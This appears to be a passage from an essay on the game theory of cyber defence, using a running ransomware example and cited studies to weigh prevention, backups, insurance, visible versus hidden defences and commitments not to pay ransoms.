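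The three-move game treats an attack as a single event, but many intrusions take time, and the defender may notice one before it does its damage. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, asks whether she should then respond. A Markov decision process models a system that moves by chance between states, with probabilities and costs that depend on the controller's action at each step.

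Kreidl's system can be normal, under attack or breached. In each period the defender can wait, defend or reset. Defending may stop an attack in progress. Resetting always returns a system under attack to normal, but may fail after a breach. The defender always knows the state and wants to minimise the long-run average cost per period.

With three states and three actions, the defender has 27 possible policies. She should wait when the system is normal and reset when it is breached, which leaves three policies that differ only in what she does during an attack.

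Suppose an attack begins with probability 0.25 in each normal period and, if she leaves it alone, succeeds with probability 0.4 in each period. Defending stops it with probability 0.6 per period. A reset costs 100 and always works. Kreidl's formulas then give these average costs per period:

| Cost of being under attack, per period | Cost of defending, per period | Wait, then reset after a breach | Defend | Reset at the first sign of attack |
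|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 70 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

In the middle row, the defender does best to let the attack run its course and then clean up. Her defence would stop most attacks, but it costs more than the resets it would save. If being under attack cost nothing in itself, even a defence that almost always works would be worth at most about 67 per period.

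Resetting at the first sign of attack is best in the bottom row, where each period under attack causes large losses. If resets are reliable, the choice between resetting early and waiting doesn't depend on how fast the attack moves. The defender resets once per attack either way, and resetting early spares her the losses from the attack but lets the next one start sooner.

The early reset that Kreidl calls "proactive" is a response to a detected attack rather than a scheduled step. Resetting a normal system is never best in this model, because perfect detectors would reveal any attack. Routine resets could make sense only if some attacks went unnoticed.

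An unreliable reset strengthens the case for acting early. If a reset after a breach works with a probability below

pF / (pF + pA),

where pA is the chance that an attack begins and pF the chance that it succeeds in a given period, resetting early beats waiting whatever the costs. In the example this threshold is about 0.62. If attacks began with probability 0.01 instead of 0.25, it would be about 0.98. Fast, infrequent attacks therefore favour early resets unless recovery after a breach is almost certain to work. The same holds if a breach would be catastrophic, unless the reset never fails.

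The model includes a loss from a breach only in periods when the reset fails, so with a perfect reset, a breach costs no more than the reset. That suits a web server that the defender can wipe and reload, but it leaves out harm that no reset can undo, such as the theft of customer records. The model also fixes the rate of attacks, so a strong defence never leads attackers to choose another target. Kreidl wrote the paper in 2010, and a journal rejected it because its reviewers found the model too simple to be very useful in practice. The objection seems fair for the numbers, but less so for the main lesson that a defender should compare the cost of a response with the cost of the recovery it avoids.

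### When prevention and recovery replace each other

If the attacker's behaviour doesn't change, prevention and recovery are substitutes. The expected loss is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the loss from it, so lowering either makes it less valuable to lower the other. In the ransomware example, backups cut the loss from a successful attack by 20. If attacks were certain, the backups would be worth 16 to a firm that has not hardened its systems and 5 to one that has.

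The attacker's response can reverse this. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) studies a two-move game without recovery. The defender first spends to lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the attacker then chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs him c, and he gains G if at least one succeeds. He makes no attempts once the chance per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−c/G). Ebel and Mitra call the spending that achieves this the "Price of Deterrence".

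In their illustration, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs him 1, and an attempt on the undefended system succeeds with probability 0.75. The defender must spend 6.88 to deter him. Up to about 2.15, more spending leads to more attempts, because the attacker needs more of them to get in. The defender still gains, as the chance of a breach falls from 93% to 63% over that range, so an increase in attempts does not mean that her defences are failing.

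Adding recovery to their illustration shows what determines whether substitution or reinforcement occurs. Suppose the defender can buy recovery capacity that halves her loss and may also halve the attacker's gain. The costs below exclude the price of this capacity.

| Effect of the recovery capacity | Best spending on prevention | Defender's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 | 6.88 |
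| Halves her loss only | 0 | 4.64 |
| Halves her loss and his gain | 3.14 | 3.14 |

If recovery doesn't reduce the attacker's gain, it replaces prevention, and the defender should tolerate the attacks. If recovery also reduces his gain, deterrence becomes cheap enough to buy. A thief who sells what he steals belongs in the middle row, while a saboteur who wants lasting damage belongs in the bottom row.

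An extortionist has to consider how well his victims can recover, because they pay only if they can't do so cheaply. *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, by Yin, Sarabi and Liu, models ransomware victims who can put effort into making attacks less likely to succeed and into backups. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) credits Laszka and colleagues with discovering that organisations can deter ransomware by coordinating their investment in backups.

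### When the defender needs both

Many ransomware gangs now steal data as well as encrypting it. Li and Liao (2021) compared ransomware that only demands a ransom with versions that also threaten to release or sell the data. Both newer kinds were generally more profitable, and Li and Liao warn that backups and a refusal to pay may not remove the incentive to attack.

Suppose, in the ransomware example, that every successful attacker also copies the firm's data and sells it for 20, which costs the firm another 20 whether or not it pays the ransom.

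| Opening move | What an attack earns the attacker | His reply | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 × 80 − 10 = 54 | Attack | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| Harden the systems | 0.25 × 80 − 10 = 10 | Attack | 20 + 0.25 × 90 = 42.5 |
| Keep offline backups | 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 | Attack | 15 + 0.8 × 70 = 71 |
| Do both | 0.25 × 20 − 10 = −5 | Stay away | 35 |

Backups alone no longer deter the attacker, and neither does hardening alone. Together they do, because backups take away the ransom and hardening makes the remaining income too uncertain to justify the cost of an attack. Backups save the firm 1 without hardening and 7.5 with it, so prevention and recovery now reinforce each other, and the firm should buy both.

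The value of backups also depends on how likely they are to work. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) includes a probability that recovery from a backup succeeds, and the original ransomware example, without data theft, is sensitive to that probability. Suppose the firm spends 50 on trying to restore and, if the attempt fails, pays the ransom anyway and loses another 70. It should try only if the chance of success is above 71%. Below that, the backups would be useless because the firm would pay at once.

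Between 71% and 79%, the firm would try to restore, but attempts would fail often enough that attacks would remain profitable. At 75%, the backup option would cost 15 + 0.8 × 67.5 = 69, more than doing nothing. The attacker stays away only above 79%, where the cost drops to 15. An intruder who can reach and destroy some firms' backups may therefore make attacks profitable again, as well as raising those firms' repair bills. Money spent on testing and isolating backups is worth most near the 79% threshold.

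### Insurance and the last move

The defender also buys insurance before the attack and uses it after. Rios Insua and colleagues treat insurance as a separate decision from the security controls because the premium depends on which controls the firm has. In their case study, the most comprehensive policy costs €700 a year for a firm with no controls and €500 for one with an anti-fire system. The cyber policy refunds 80% of listed expenses, including losses from extortion.

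The best plan in the study includes the comprehensive insurance policy. With a budget of €8,000, the firm must drop its anti-fire system and switch to a cheaper service for absorbing floods of traffic, but it keeps the insurance. The comprehensive policy is only slightly better than a traditional one, with an expected utility of 0.9954 against 0.9950.

The study's game ends after the attack, so insurance can only reduce the defender's loss. In a three-move game, it can also change which recovery action is cheapest for the defender. The table shows the ransomware firm's own remaining loss after a successful attack under three policies, each of which refunds 80% of the losses it covers.

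| Policy | Pay the ransom | Restore with backups | Restore without backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Covers the ransom only | 22 | 50 | 100 |
| Covers restoration only | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Covers every loss, including disruption | 14 | 10 | 20 |

An insurance policy that covers only the ransom cancels the benefit of the backups, because the firm would now rather pay the ransom, and the attacker knows this and attacks. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is 0.8 × 48 = 38.4, and the firm's total expected cost is 71, compared with 15 without insurance.

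A policy that covers only restoration has the opposite effect. Even a firm without backups would refuse to pay the ransom, because restoring would cost it only 20. The attacker would stay away, and the insurer would have no claims to pay. At any premium below 15, this policy would be a cheaper deterrent than backups, provided the attacker knew about it and the insurer could bear a loss of 80 if the attacker struck anyway.

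If the policy refunds the same share of every loss, the firm makes the same choices as it would without insurance. If the premium equals expected claims, the firm's average cost doesn't change either. The policy still helps a firm that could not survive a large loss, because it replaces an uncertain bill with a smaller and steadier one.

Yin and colleagues also analyse a game between a defender and an insurer, but the attacker in that game makes no strategic choices. The game can show how a firm and its insurer deal with a given level of threat. It can't show whether a policy that pays ransoms would prompt attacks that the firm's backups had deterred.

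## What changes if the attacker cannot see the defences?

The best plan for the firm in the ransomware example is to spend 15 on backups and nothing on hardening, because the attacker sees the backups, works out that the firm won't pay, and stays away. If he couldn't see them, he would have to act on what he expects such a firm to have bought, and the game would be simultaneous.

### If he sees nothing

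Let q be the probability that the attacker strikes. If the attacker can't see the firm's purchases, they can't change q, so the firm compares its four opening moves at a given q. All costs are in thousands of euros.

| Opening move | Expected cost | At q = 0 | At q = 0.2 | At q = 0.52 | At q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 56q | 0 | 11.2 | 29.1 | 56 |
| Harden the systems | 20 + 17.5q | 20 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 37.5 |
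| Keep offline backups | 15 + 40q | 15 | 23 | 35.8 | 55 |
| Do both | 35 + 12.5q | 35 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 |

Backups alone cost less than doing nothing only if q is above 0.94, and less than hardening only if q is below 0.22. No value of q meets both conditions, so backups alone are never a best reply. Combining backups with hardening would cost less than hardening alone only if q were above 3, which is impossible. The firm therefore does nothing if q is below about 0.52 and hardens if it is above.

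The attacker can follow this reasoning without seeing the defences. Whichever of the two options the firm chooses, it has no backups and will pay, so an attack earns him 38 or 5. He is therefore certain to attack, and the firm's best reply is to harden. This is the only equilibrium, and it costs the firm 37.5 instead of 15.

The difference of 22.5 is the value to the firm of being seen, since backups that he can't see deter nobody.

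An attacker who cannot see a firm's defences learns nothing from its claim to have backups unless he can check it, because a firm without backups would gain just as much by making the same claim.

Some attackers may strike every firm without checking for backups, while the rest check first and avoid firms that have them. Backups then cost the firm 15 plus 40 times the fraction of attackers who don't check. This is less than the 37.5 that hardening costs if at least 44% of attackers check. A later section covers the evidence on what real intruders learn before they strike.

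### If what he sees may be wrong

The usual argument for moving first assumes that the second player sees exactly what the first did. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the observation is slightly unreliable.

The argument concerns equilibria in pure strategies, where nobody randomises and the second player therefore already knows what the first will do. If he receives a report that contradicts this, he ignores it as wrong. The first player then can't influence him by choosing differently, so the game has the same equilibria as if the second player saw nothing. The result requires the second player to have a single best reply to each of the first player's moves.

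Suppose the ransomware attacker scans the firm before deciding whether to attack. The scan shows only whether backups exist, and it is wrong 5% of the time either way. It is still an equilibrium for the firm to harden and the attacker to attack with certainty. The attacker expects a hardened firm without backups, so he treats a report of backups as an error and attacks anyway. A firm that bought backups instead of hardening would therefore still be attacked, and would pay 55.

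The firm and the attacker are no longer in equilibrium when the firm keeps backups and the attacker attacks only if the scan finds none. If the firm always kept backups, the attacker would treat every report of "no backups" as a mistake and stay away. The firm could then stop buying backups and save 15.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. They showed that if the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

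The ransomware game has one too. Let x be the chance that the firm does nothing instead of keeping backups, and r the chance that the attacker strikes after a report of "no backups". He stays away after a report of backups. Each player will randomise only between options that are equally good, which gives two equations:

15 + 0.05r × 40 = 0.95r × 56

0.95x × 38 = 0.05(1 − x) × 10

The left side of the first equation is the firm's cost with backups, when the attacker strikes only if the scan wrongly reports that there are none. The right side is its cost without backups. The second equation equates the attacker's expected gain from firms that lack backups with the expected loss from firms that the scan has misreported. The solution is x = 0.014 and r = 0.29, so the firm skips backups about 1.4% of the time and the attacker strikes about 29% of the time after a report of "no backups". The report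 is worth acting on only because the firm occasionally skips backups. The firm's expected cost is about 15.6.

This equilibrium survives much worse scans.

| Chance that the scan is wrong | How often the firm skips backups | How often he strikes after "no backups" | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 27% | 15.1 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 29% | 15.6 |
| 20% | 6% | 41% | 18.3 |
| 40% | 15% | 85% | 28.6 |

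Just above 40%, hardening becomes cheaper and the equilibrium no longer holds. Below that level, a firm with real backups gains from a more accurate scan, so it has a reason to make its backups easy to confirm.

With the 5% scan there is also a third equilibrium, in which the firm hardens 97% of the time and keeps backups 3% of the time. It costs the firm 37.1, almost as much as if the attacker saw nothing. Theory only partly helps predict which equilibrium the players will reach. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that in generic games at least one of the subgame-perfect outcomes under perfect observation has equilibria close to it when the noise is small, but it does not show whether people will play them.

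Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students playing for money. A leader chose one of two actions, then a follower received a signal of that choice and chose between the same two. The follower earned most by matching the leader. The leader would earn 4.80 marks if both played the action that suits a first mover, and 3.20 if both played the other. But if the follower's choice was fixed, the leader earned more by not playing the first-mover action. If Bagwell's pure equilibrium described behaviour, leaders would therefore give up that action as soon as the signals became unreliable.

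Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against a different follower each time.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing the first-mover action in round 1 | In round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In Huck and Müller's experiment with 10% noise, the first round seemed to support Bagwell, but the leaders moved towards the first-mover action as they gained experience. The samples are small, and the followers knew the exact error rate, which an intruder reading a scan doesn't. Still, the experiment is a reason to expect that occasional observation errors won't destroy deterrence when the same kind of encounter happens many times.

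### If looking costs him something

An attacker may be able to see the defences perfectly, but only by spending time or money. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, if looking takes even a little time or money, the players get the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't look at all. Its main examples are firms competing on quantity or price. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is sure what he will find won't spend anything to look, and a leader has no reason to act as if he is being watched when he isn't.

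The ransomware example is less fragile. Suppose a perfect scan costs the attacker 1. In one equilibrium, the firm skips backups 2.6% of the time, and the attacker scans 27% of the time and attacks only if he finds none. His average gain from scanning is then 0.026 × 38 − 1 ≈ 0, so he is indifferent between scanning and staying away. The firm's cost is 15 with backups, because he never attacks a firm that has them, and averages 0.27 × 56 ≈ 15 without them. The firm does as well as if the attacker always scanned for free. There is also still an equilibrium in which the firm hardens and the attacker attacks without scanning.

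Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a similar result in contests where the second mover can pay for a more precise signal. There is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. The extreme result therefore seems a poor guide to criminals who scan thousands of addresses at little cost.

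### Showing the policy and hiding the draw

So far the attacker either has or has not seen what the firm bought. He might instead know the probability that the defender chooses each option, but not which one she has chosen. For example, drivers may know that airport police search one car in ten, but not whether the police will search theirs.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) includes a small game that shows how a leader can gain from this. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

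| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more from a than from b. If they move simultaneously she plays a, he plays c, and she gets 1. If she commits to b and he sees it, he plays d and she gets 2. If she commits to choosing between a and b with equal probability, and he knows the probabilities but not the result, he is indifferent between c and d. If he then plays d, she gets 2.5. (She can make sure of nearly as much by playing b slightly more than half the time.)

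Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove more generally that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well in equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The basic reason is that she could always commit to her Nash strategy. The result assumes that the follower knows the probabilities and responds as well as he can. With three or more players most of their conclusions fail, so a defender who faces several gangs can't rely on them.

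The guarantee also fails if the follower sees the result of the random draw. If a defender can monitor only one of two servers and the attacker sees which one, he attacks the other. She would do better to choose at random and keep the result secret.

Committing to a random policy can even reduce the ransomware firm's cost below 15. Suppose the firm has many similar branches, each facing the game in the example, and backs up a random 80% of them. An attacker who knows the percentage but can't tell which branches have backups expects 0.2 × 38 − 0.8 × 10 = −0.4 from attacking a branch, so he stays away and the firm spends an average of 12 per branch. But if he can find out which branches lack backups before he attacks, he will attack those, and the average cost rises to 12 + 0.2 × 56 = 23.2, so the firm should back up every branch.

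Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, raise this objection to models in which the attacker sees the policy but not the draw. In their model, a defender repeatedly takes back control of computers that an attacker may have compromised, for example by changing encryption keys. The attacker sees all of the defender's moves, but the defender can't see the attacker's. The paper notes that the defender can still get a higher payoff by announcing her strategy first than in a Nash equilibrium.

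### When it makes no difference whether he is watching

A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has studied her defences, but Korzhyk and colleagues find a large class of games in which she doesn't need to know. In their security games, she assigns a fixed number of resources, such as patrols, to targets, and the attacker chooses one target. Covering a target always helps her and hurts him, but they can value the targets differently.

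Their main condition is that if a patrol can cover a set of targets, it can also cover any part of that set. Under this condition, any strategy that is best for the defender when the attacker observes her is also a Nash equilibrium strategy when he doesn't. If there are several Nash equilibria, she can use any of her equilibrium strategies, because each forms an equilibrium with any of his. The police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, which a program based on these games helped to schedule, meet the condition. Air marshals don't, because they must fly a whole tour and return to where they started.

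An example with four targets shows what can go wrong. One patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker is interested only in targets 1 and 2.

| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if not | Attacker's payoff if covered | Attacker's payoff if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

If the attacker can't see the patrol, the defender always covers the first pair, so he attacks target 2 and she gets −2. If he can see her policy, she covers the first pair only half the time. Each target is then worth 3.5 to him, and if he breaks the tie in her favour, he attacks target 1 and she gets 9.5. Leaving targets uncovered helps her only because he can see her policy.

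In random tests, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the two kinds of strategy rarely conflicted even when the condition failed. The strategies conflicted fairly often when the attacker could strike several targets at once, as intruders in computer networks commonly do.

In these games, unlike in the ransomware example, the defender's resources also cost her nothing to use, and the attacker always attacks something. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) includes a cost for protecting each facility, a cost for attacking one, and the option of not attacking. To illustrate the results with a single facility, suppose that its loss costs the defender 100 and is worth 100 to the attacker, who pays 20 to attack. If she protects it with probability 0.8, his expected gain from attacking is 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so he has no reason to attack.

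| Price of full protection | Protection if he can't see it | Her cost | Protection if he can see it | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 110 | 0 | 100 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 130 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When protection is cheap, the defender chooses the same level whether or not the attacker can see it, but she saves money if he can, because he stops attacking. If he can't see it, he has to attack half the time, or she would stop protecting the facility. At a price of 110, protection is worth buying only if he can see it. At 130, deterrence costs more than the loss it prevents, so letting him see the protection doesn't help.

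Wu and Amin prove that the same three ranges exist with many facilities. To deter the attacker completely, the defender must protect every facility that would be worth attacking if unprotected. If she can't afford that, she gains nothing by moving first. A firm that visibly hardens its main servers but leaves an old branch office exposed may just direct the attacker to the branch office.

### Secrecy and surprise

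Some defences work better if the attacker doesn't expect them. Brown and colleagues studied how to detect one person crossing from Mexico into the United States near Yuma, Arizona. The infiltrator knows the routes and picks the one where the border patrol is least likely to detect him.

| Security measures | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| No improvements | 0.04 |
| One checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 road segments, all visible | 0.07 |
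| The same with a second checkpoint, all visible | 0.11 |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | 0.6 |

If the attacker can see the measures, he avoids the best-guarded places, so the extra equipment achieves little. If they are hidden, he still takes the route through downtown Yuma that had looked safest, and runs into the sensors and roadblocks there. The visible and hidden packages differ, so the rise from 0.11 to 0.6 doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone. Brown and colleagues also trust the comparison more than the figures themselves.

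They warn that the infiltrator "will eventually catch on to the ruse", because the game will be played many times. They suggest that zero-sum game theory with randomised strategies may then be the right tool. Suppose two routes are equally good and the defender has one hidden sensor that catches 60% of those who pass it. If she leaves it on one route, it catches 60% until the infiltrators learn where it is, and then nobody. If she moves it between the routes at random, it catches 30% on average indefinitely, even if they know how she decides.

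In a zero-sum game, the defender loses nothing by revealing its randomised policy, as long as the actual random draw stays secret. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the simultaneous and leader-follower solutions coincide in such games. The ransomware firm gains from showing its defence, unlike a defender facing a pure saboteur, because its attacker wants money and would rather not attack than lose money.

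### Deception and signalling

A visible defence can also reveal information that the defender would rather hide from the attacker. If she suddenly guards one building heavily, he may conclude that it is valuable or was weak. Rios and Rios Insua trace this problem to work by Robert Powell and by Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier. Game theorists call this a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other uses her action to revise his beliefs about it.

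In an example by Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has split her resources equally between two sites. The attacker knows the total but not the split. She can move some resources from one site to the other, and he sees any move before attacking one site. The chance that an attack fails equals the share of her resources at that site. If he knew the original split, she should move nothing, and an attack on either site would fail half the time.

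However, she thinks he believes that site 1 has more than half of her resources. Rios and Rios Insua simulate how he would reason and find that she should move 15% of her resources from site 1 to site 2. He takes the move as a sign that site 1 had resources to spare, still expects site 2 to be weaker, and attacks it with probability 0.94. Site 2 now has 65% of the resources, so the attack fails with probability 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.63. If she moved much more, he would realise that site 1 had become weaker.

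The deception depends on the defender's estimate of the attacker's beliefs. It helps her as long as he attacks site 2 more than half the time. If she has misjudged him and he attacks site 1, the attack fails only 35% of the time, less often than if she had done nothing.

The ransomware firm could try a simpler deception, an imitation of backups that the attacker can't tell from real ones. Suppose the imitation costs 10. If the attacker always stayed away from firms that appeared to have backups, every firm would buy the imitation. In the best equilibrium for the firm, about a fifth of apparent backups are false, he attacks 31% of the firms that appear to have backups, and the firm's expected cost is 27.5. Cheap imitations therefore harm firms with real backups, which have to find evidence that is harder to fake.

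### What to show and what to hide

The table gives the ransomware firm's equilibrium cost according to which of its controls the attacker can see before he decides. The last column uses the version in which he also steals and sells data.

| What he can see | Ransom only | Ransom and stolen data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Hardening only | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Backups only | 15 | 42.5 |
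| Both | 15 | 35 |

Showing only the hardening achieves nothing, and it may even let the attacker infer that the firm will pay the ransom. Backups cost 15 but save a hardened firm only 5, so the firm has no reason to buy them. Showing the backups is enough against an attacker who only wants a ransom. If the attacker also sells data, the firm has to show both the hardening and the backups.

A defender should therefore show the attacker, in a form he can check, the defences that make an attack unprofitable, but only if they cover everything he would otherwise attack. She should hide details that would help him get round them, such as where the sensors are, when checks run and how random choices turned out. Controls that slow him down or catch him without deterring him are usually more useful when hidden, at least until he learns to expect them.

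A firm can gain by revealing some facts about a control and hiding others. For example, it gains if the attacker knows that it has tested offline backups, but loses if he knows where they are and can destroy them. A firm that has no backups to show can only promise not to pay a ransom, and the attacker would need some reason to believe it.

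## Does it pay to fix the response to an attack in advance?

The firm facing ransomware could not credibly threaten never to pay, because without backups it would pay once attacked. If it could commit to refusing, it would no longer need backups to make the threat credible, so the ability to commit is worth up to 15 to this firm (in thousands of euros, as before). It is worth up to 37.5 to a firm that can't keep backups and would otherwise harden its systems and pay when attacked.

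Before an attack, a firm without backups gains from a policy of refusing to pay because the policy keeps attackers away. After an attack, the policy can no longer prevent it, and paying (70) is cheaper than restoring (100). Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who analysed the problem in 1977, gave the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain and declares that it will never build flood defences there. People build the houses anyway because they foresee that, once the houses are standing, the government would rather build the defences than let them flood.

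The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, because an opponent can exploit her freedom to give way. This works only if the opponent knows she has given up the options and she cannot easily get them back. A firm's policy of never paying ransoms therefore will not deter attackers if it is secret or if the directors can quickly reverse it.

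### What a believed rule is worth

Some attacks may come even if the rule makes them unprofitable, because the attacker may not have heard of the rule or may not want money. Let x be the probability of such an attack.

| Policy | Expected cost | At x = 0 | At x = 0.2 | At x = 0.375 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay, no protection | 80x | 0 | 16 | 30 | 80 |
| Keep offline backups | 15 + 40x | 15 | 23 | 30 | 55 |
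| Never pay, and harden | 20 + 25x | 20 | 25 | 29.4 | 45 |
| Harden, and pay if attacked | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The rule alone is cheaper than backups only when x is below 0.375. A firm that can also harden its systems should do so once x passes about 0.36. If x is above 0.7, the firm is better off without the rule, because it will probably be attacked anyway and paying is cheaper.

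The extortionist can be deterred without being certain that the firm will refuse to pay. Attacking an unprotected firm that always pays earns him 48 on average, before his costs of 10, so he stays away if he thinks the chance of payment is below 21%. If the firm has hardened its systems, he stays away if he thinks that chance is below 67%. Hardening therefore makes a promise not to pay more effective when he doubts it, because he needs to be only about one-third sure that the firm will keep it.

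### Refusing to bargain with hostage-takers

Governments faced the same problem with terrorists before ransomware existed. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In their game, the government first spends money to make hostage-taking more likely to fail, the terrorists decide whether to try it, and the government then gives in or refuses.

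The usual argument for pledging never to negotiate with terrorists is that they will take no hostages if they expect to gain nothing. Lapan and Sandler found that this holds only if the terrorists believe the pledge and want only what the government could concede. If they also value publicity or a massacre, they may attack a government that will certainly refuse. The government must also prefer refusing whoever the hostages turn out to be. It learns who they are only after making its pledge, and it may give in if they matter enough. The Reagan administration publicly refused to bargain with terrorists and then sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon.

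In the ransomware example, a promise not to pay can leave the firm worse off than no promise if the firm breaks it after severe attacks. Suppose the firm without backups would suffer a penalty of 40 for breaking its promise, which raises the cost of paying to 110. It then refuses to pay after an ordinary attack, which costs 100 to repair. But if one successful attack in four is severe and would cost 200 to repair, the firm pays in those cases. The attacker then expects to earn 0.25 × 48 − 10 = 2, so he attacks. The firm's expected cost is 0.8 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 110) = 82, compared with 56 if it had made no promise and paid every time.

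*Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali pirates case* applies the three-move game to a company that sends a fishing ship past Somalia. The owner can sail unprotected, hire one or two armed guards, or take the long route round Africa. If pirates seize the ship, she can ignore their demands, pay 2.3 million euros or ask the navy to free it. With a money value put on the likely deaths, paying costs her 1.98 million euros less than a naval rescue, whatever she did earlier, so she always pays.

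The paper assumes that the pirates take the shipowner's opening move as a sign of how tough she will be later. If she hires one guard, they put the chance of a naval rescue at about 59% and the chance of a ransom at about 40%. The estimated probability that they attack her ship is then only 1.8%, compared with 19% if she has no guard.

Part of her protection therefore comes from a belief that the pirates would abandon after a single kidnapping. If hers were the only ship at risk and the pirates knew that she would pay, attacking would be worthwhile under about 97% of the attitudes to risk that the paper considers possible for them. If they were certain that the navy would come, attacking would never be worthwhile. The paper suggests adding a cost for paying, to reflect the political harm a ransom does. On its figures, she would choose the navy only if that cost exceeded 1.98 million euros.

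### Contracts, insurers and agents

A promise binds the firm only if it changes what the firm will want to do after an attack. In the ransomware example, a firm without backups has to lose more than 30 by breaking a promise not to pay, because restoring costs it 30 more than paying.

The firm could arrange this by contract, for instance by agreeing to give a business partner 40 if it pays a ransom. After an attack, however, both would want to change the contract. The partner receives nothing if the firm refuses to pay the attacker, so it should accept 10 to waive the rest. The firm would then pay the ransom at a total cost of 80 instead of restoring for 100. An attacker who foresees this will ignore the contract. The contract would work better if the money went to many people who could not easily negotiate together.

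Insurance has the same weakness. Under the policy that covers only restoration, a firm that refuses to pay the ransom loses 20 and the insurer loses 80. If the insurer instead agreed to refund 55 of the 70 that paying the ransom costs, the firm would lose 15 and the insurer 55, so both would be better off. The policy therefore deters attackers only if they expect the insurer to enforce its terms even when doing so is expensive.

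An insurer with thousands of customers has a reason to be strict, since each ransom it refunds encourages attacks on the others. Schelling made a similar point about car insurers, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can because they have a reputation to protect in later accidents. But an insurer with a small share of the market bears most of the cost of a refusal and receives little of the benefit. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the security firm GuidePoint considers insurance one of the factors that can influence a victim's decision to pay.

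The firm could also give the decision to an agent with orders to refuse, but it can usually dismiss the agent or change the orders. Even a firm that keeps its promise can't stop someone else from paying. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* describes attackers who contact a victim's customers directly, and some large customers who helped fund the ransom. Veeam, which sells backup software, owns Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims.

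### Reputation

A firm that expects many attackers may refuse to pay the first one to deter the rest. Suppose attackers leave the ransomware firm alone as long as it has never paid, but once it has paid, it must spend 15 on backups in every later round. Refusing costs it an extra 30 now and saves 15 per round afterwards, so refusing is worthwhile if the firm expects more than two further rounds.

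This reasoning breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. The firm will pay in that round, because it has no later attacks to prevent. Refusing in the round before would then prevent no later attacks either, so the firm pays there too, and the same applies to every earlier round. Reinhard Selten described this as the chain-store paradox in 1978. In 1982, two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, showed how a little uncertainty can restore the value of a reputation. If attackers think there is a small chance that a firm would never pay, a firm that would rather pay can gain by refusing early on, so that attackers mistake it for one that never would.

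Attackers also have to learn what the firm did. Gangs name many of the victims who refuse to pay on websites where they leak stolen data, but most settlements are private. The gangs themselves change quickly. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, the security company Check Point counted 117 groups that claimed at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, and 42 of them had never been seen to claim one before. A firm's refusal to pay last year may therefore have no influence on a gang that formed this summer.

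Veeam reports that 69% of organisations that paid a ransom were attacked more than once. There is no matching figure for organisations that refused, so this does not show that paying damages a firm's reputation. Weak security could explain both the payment and the repeated attacks.

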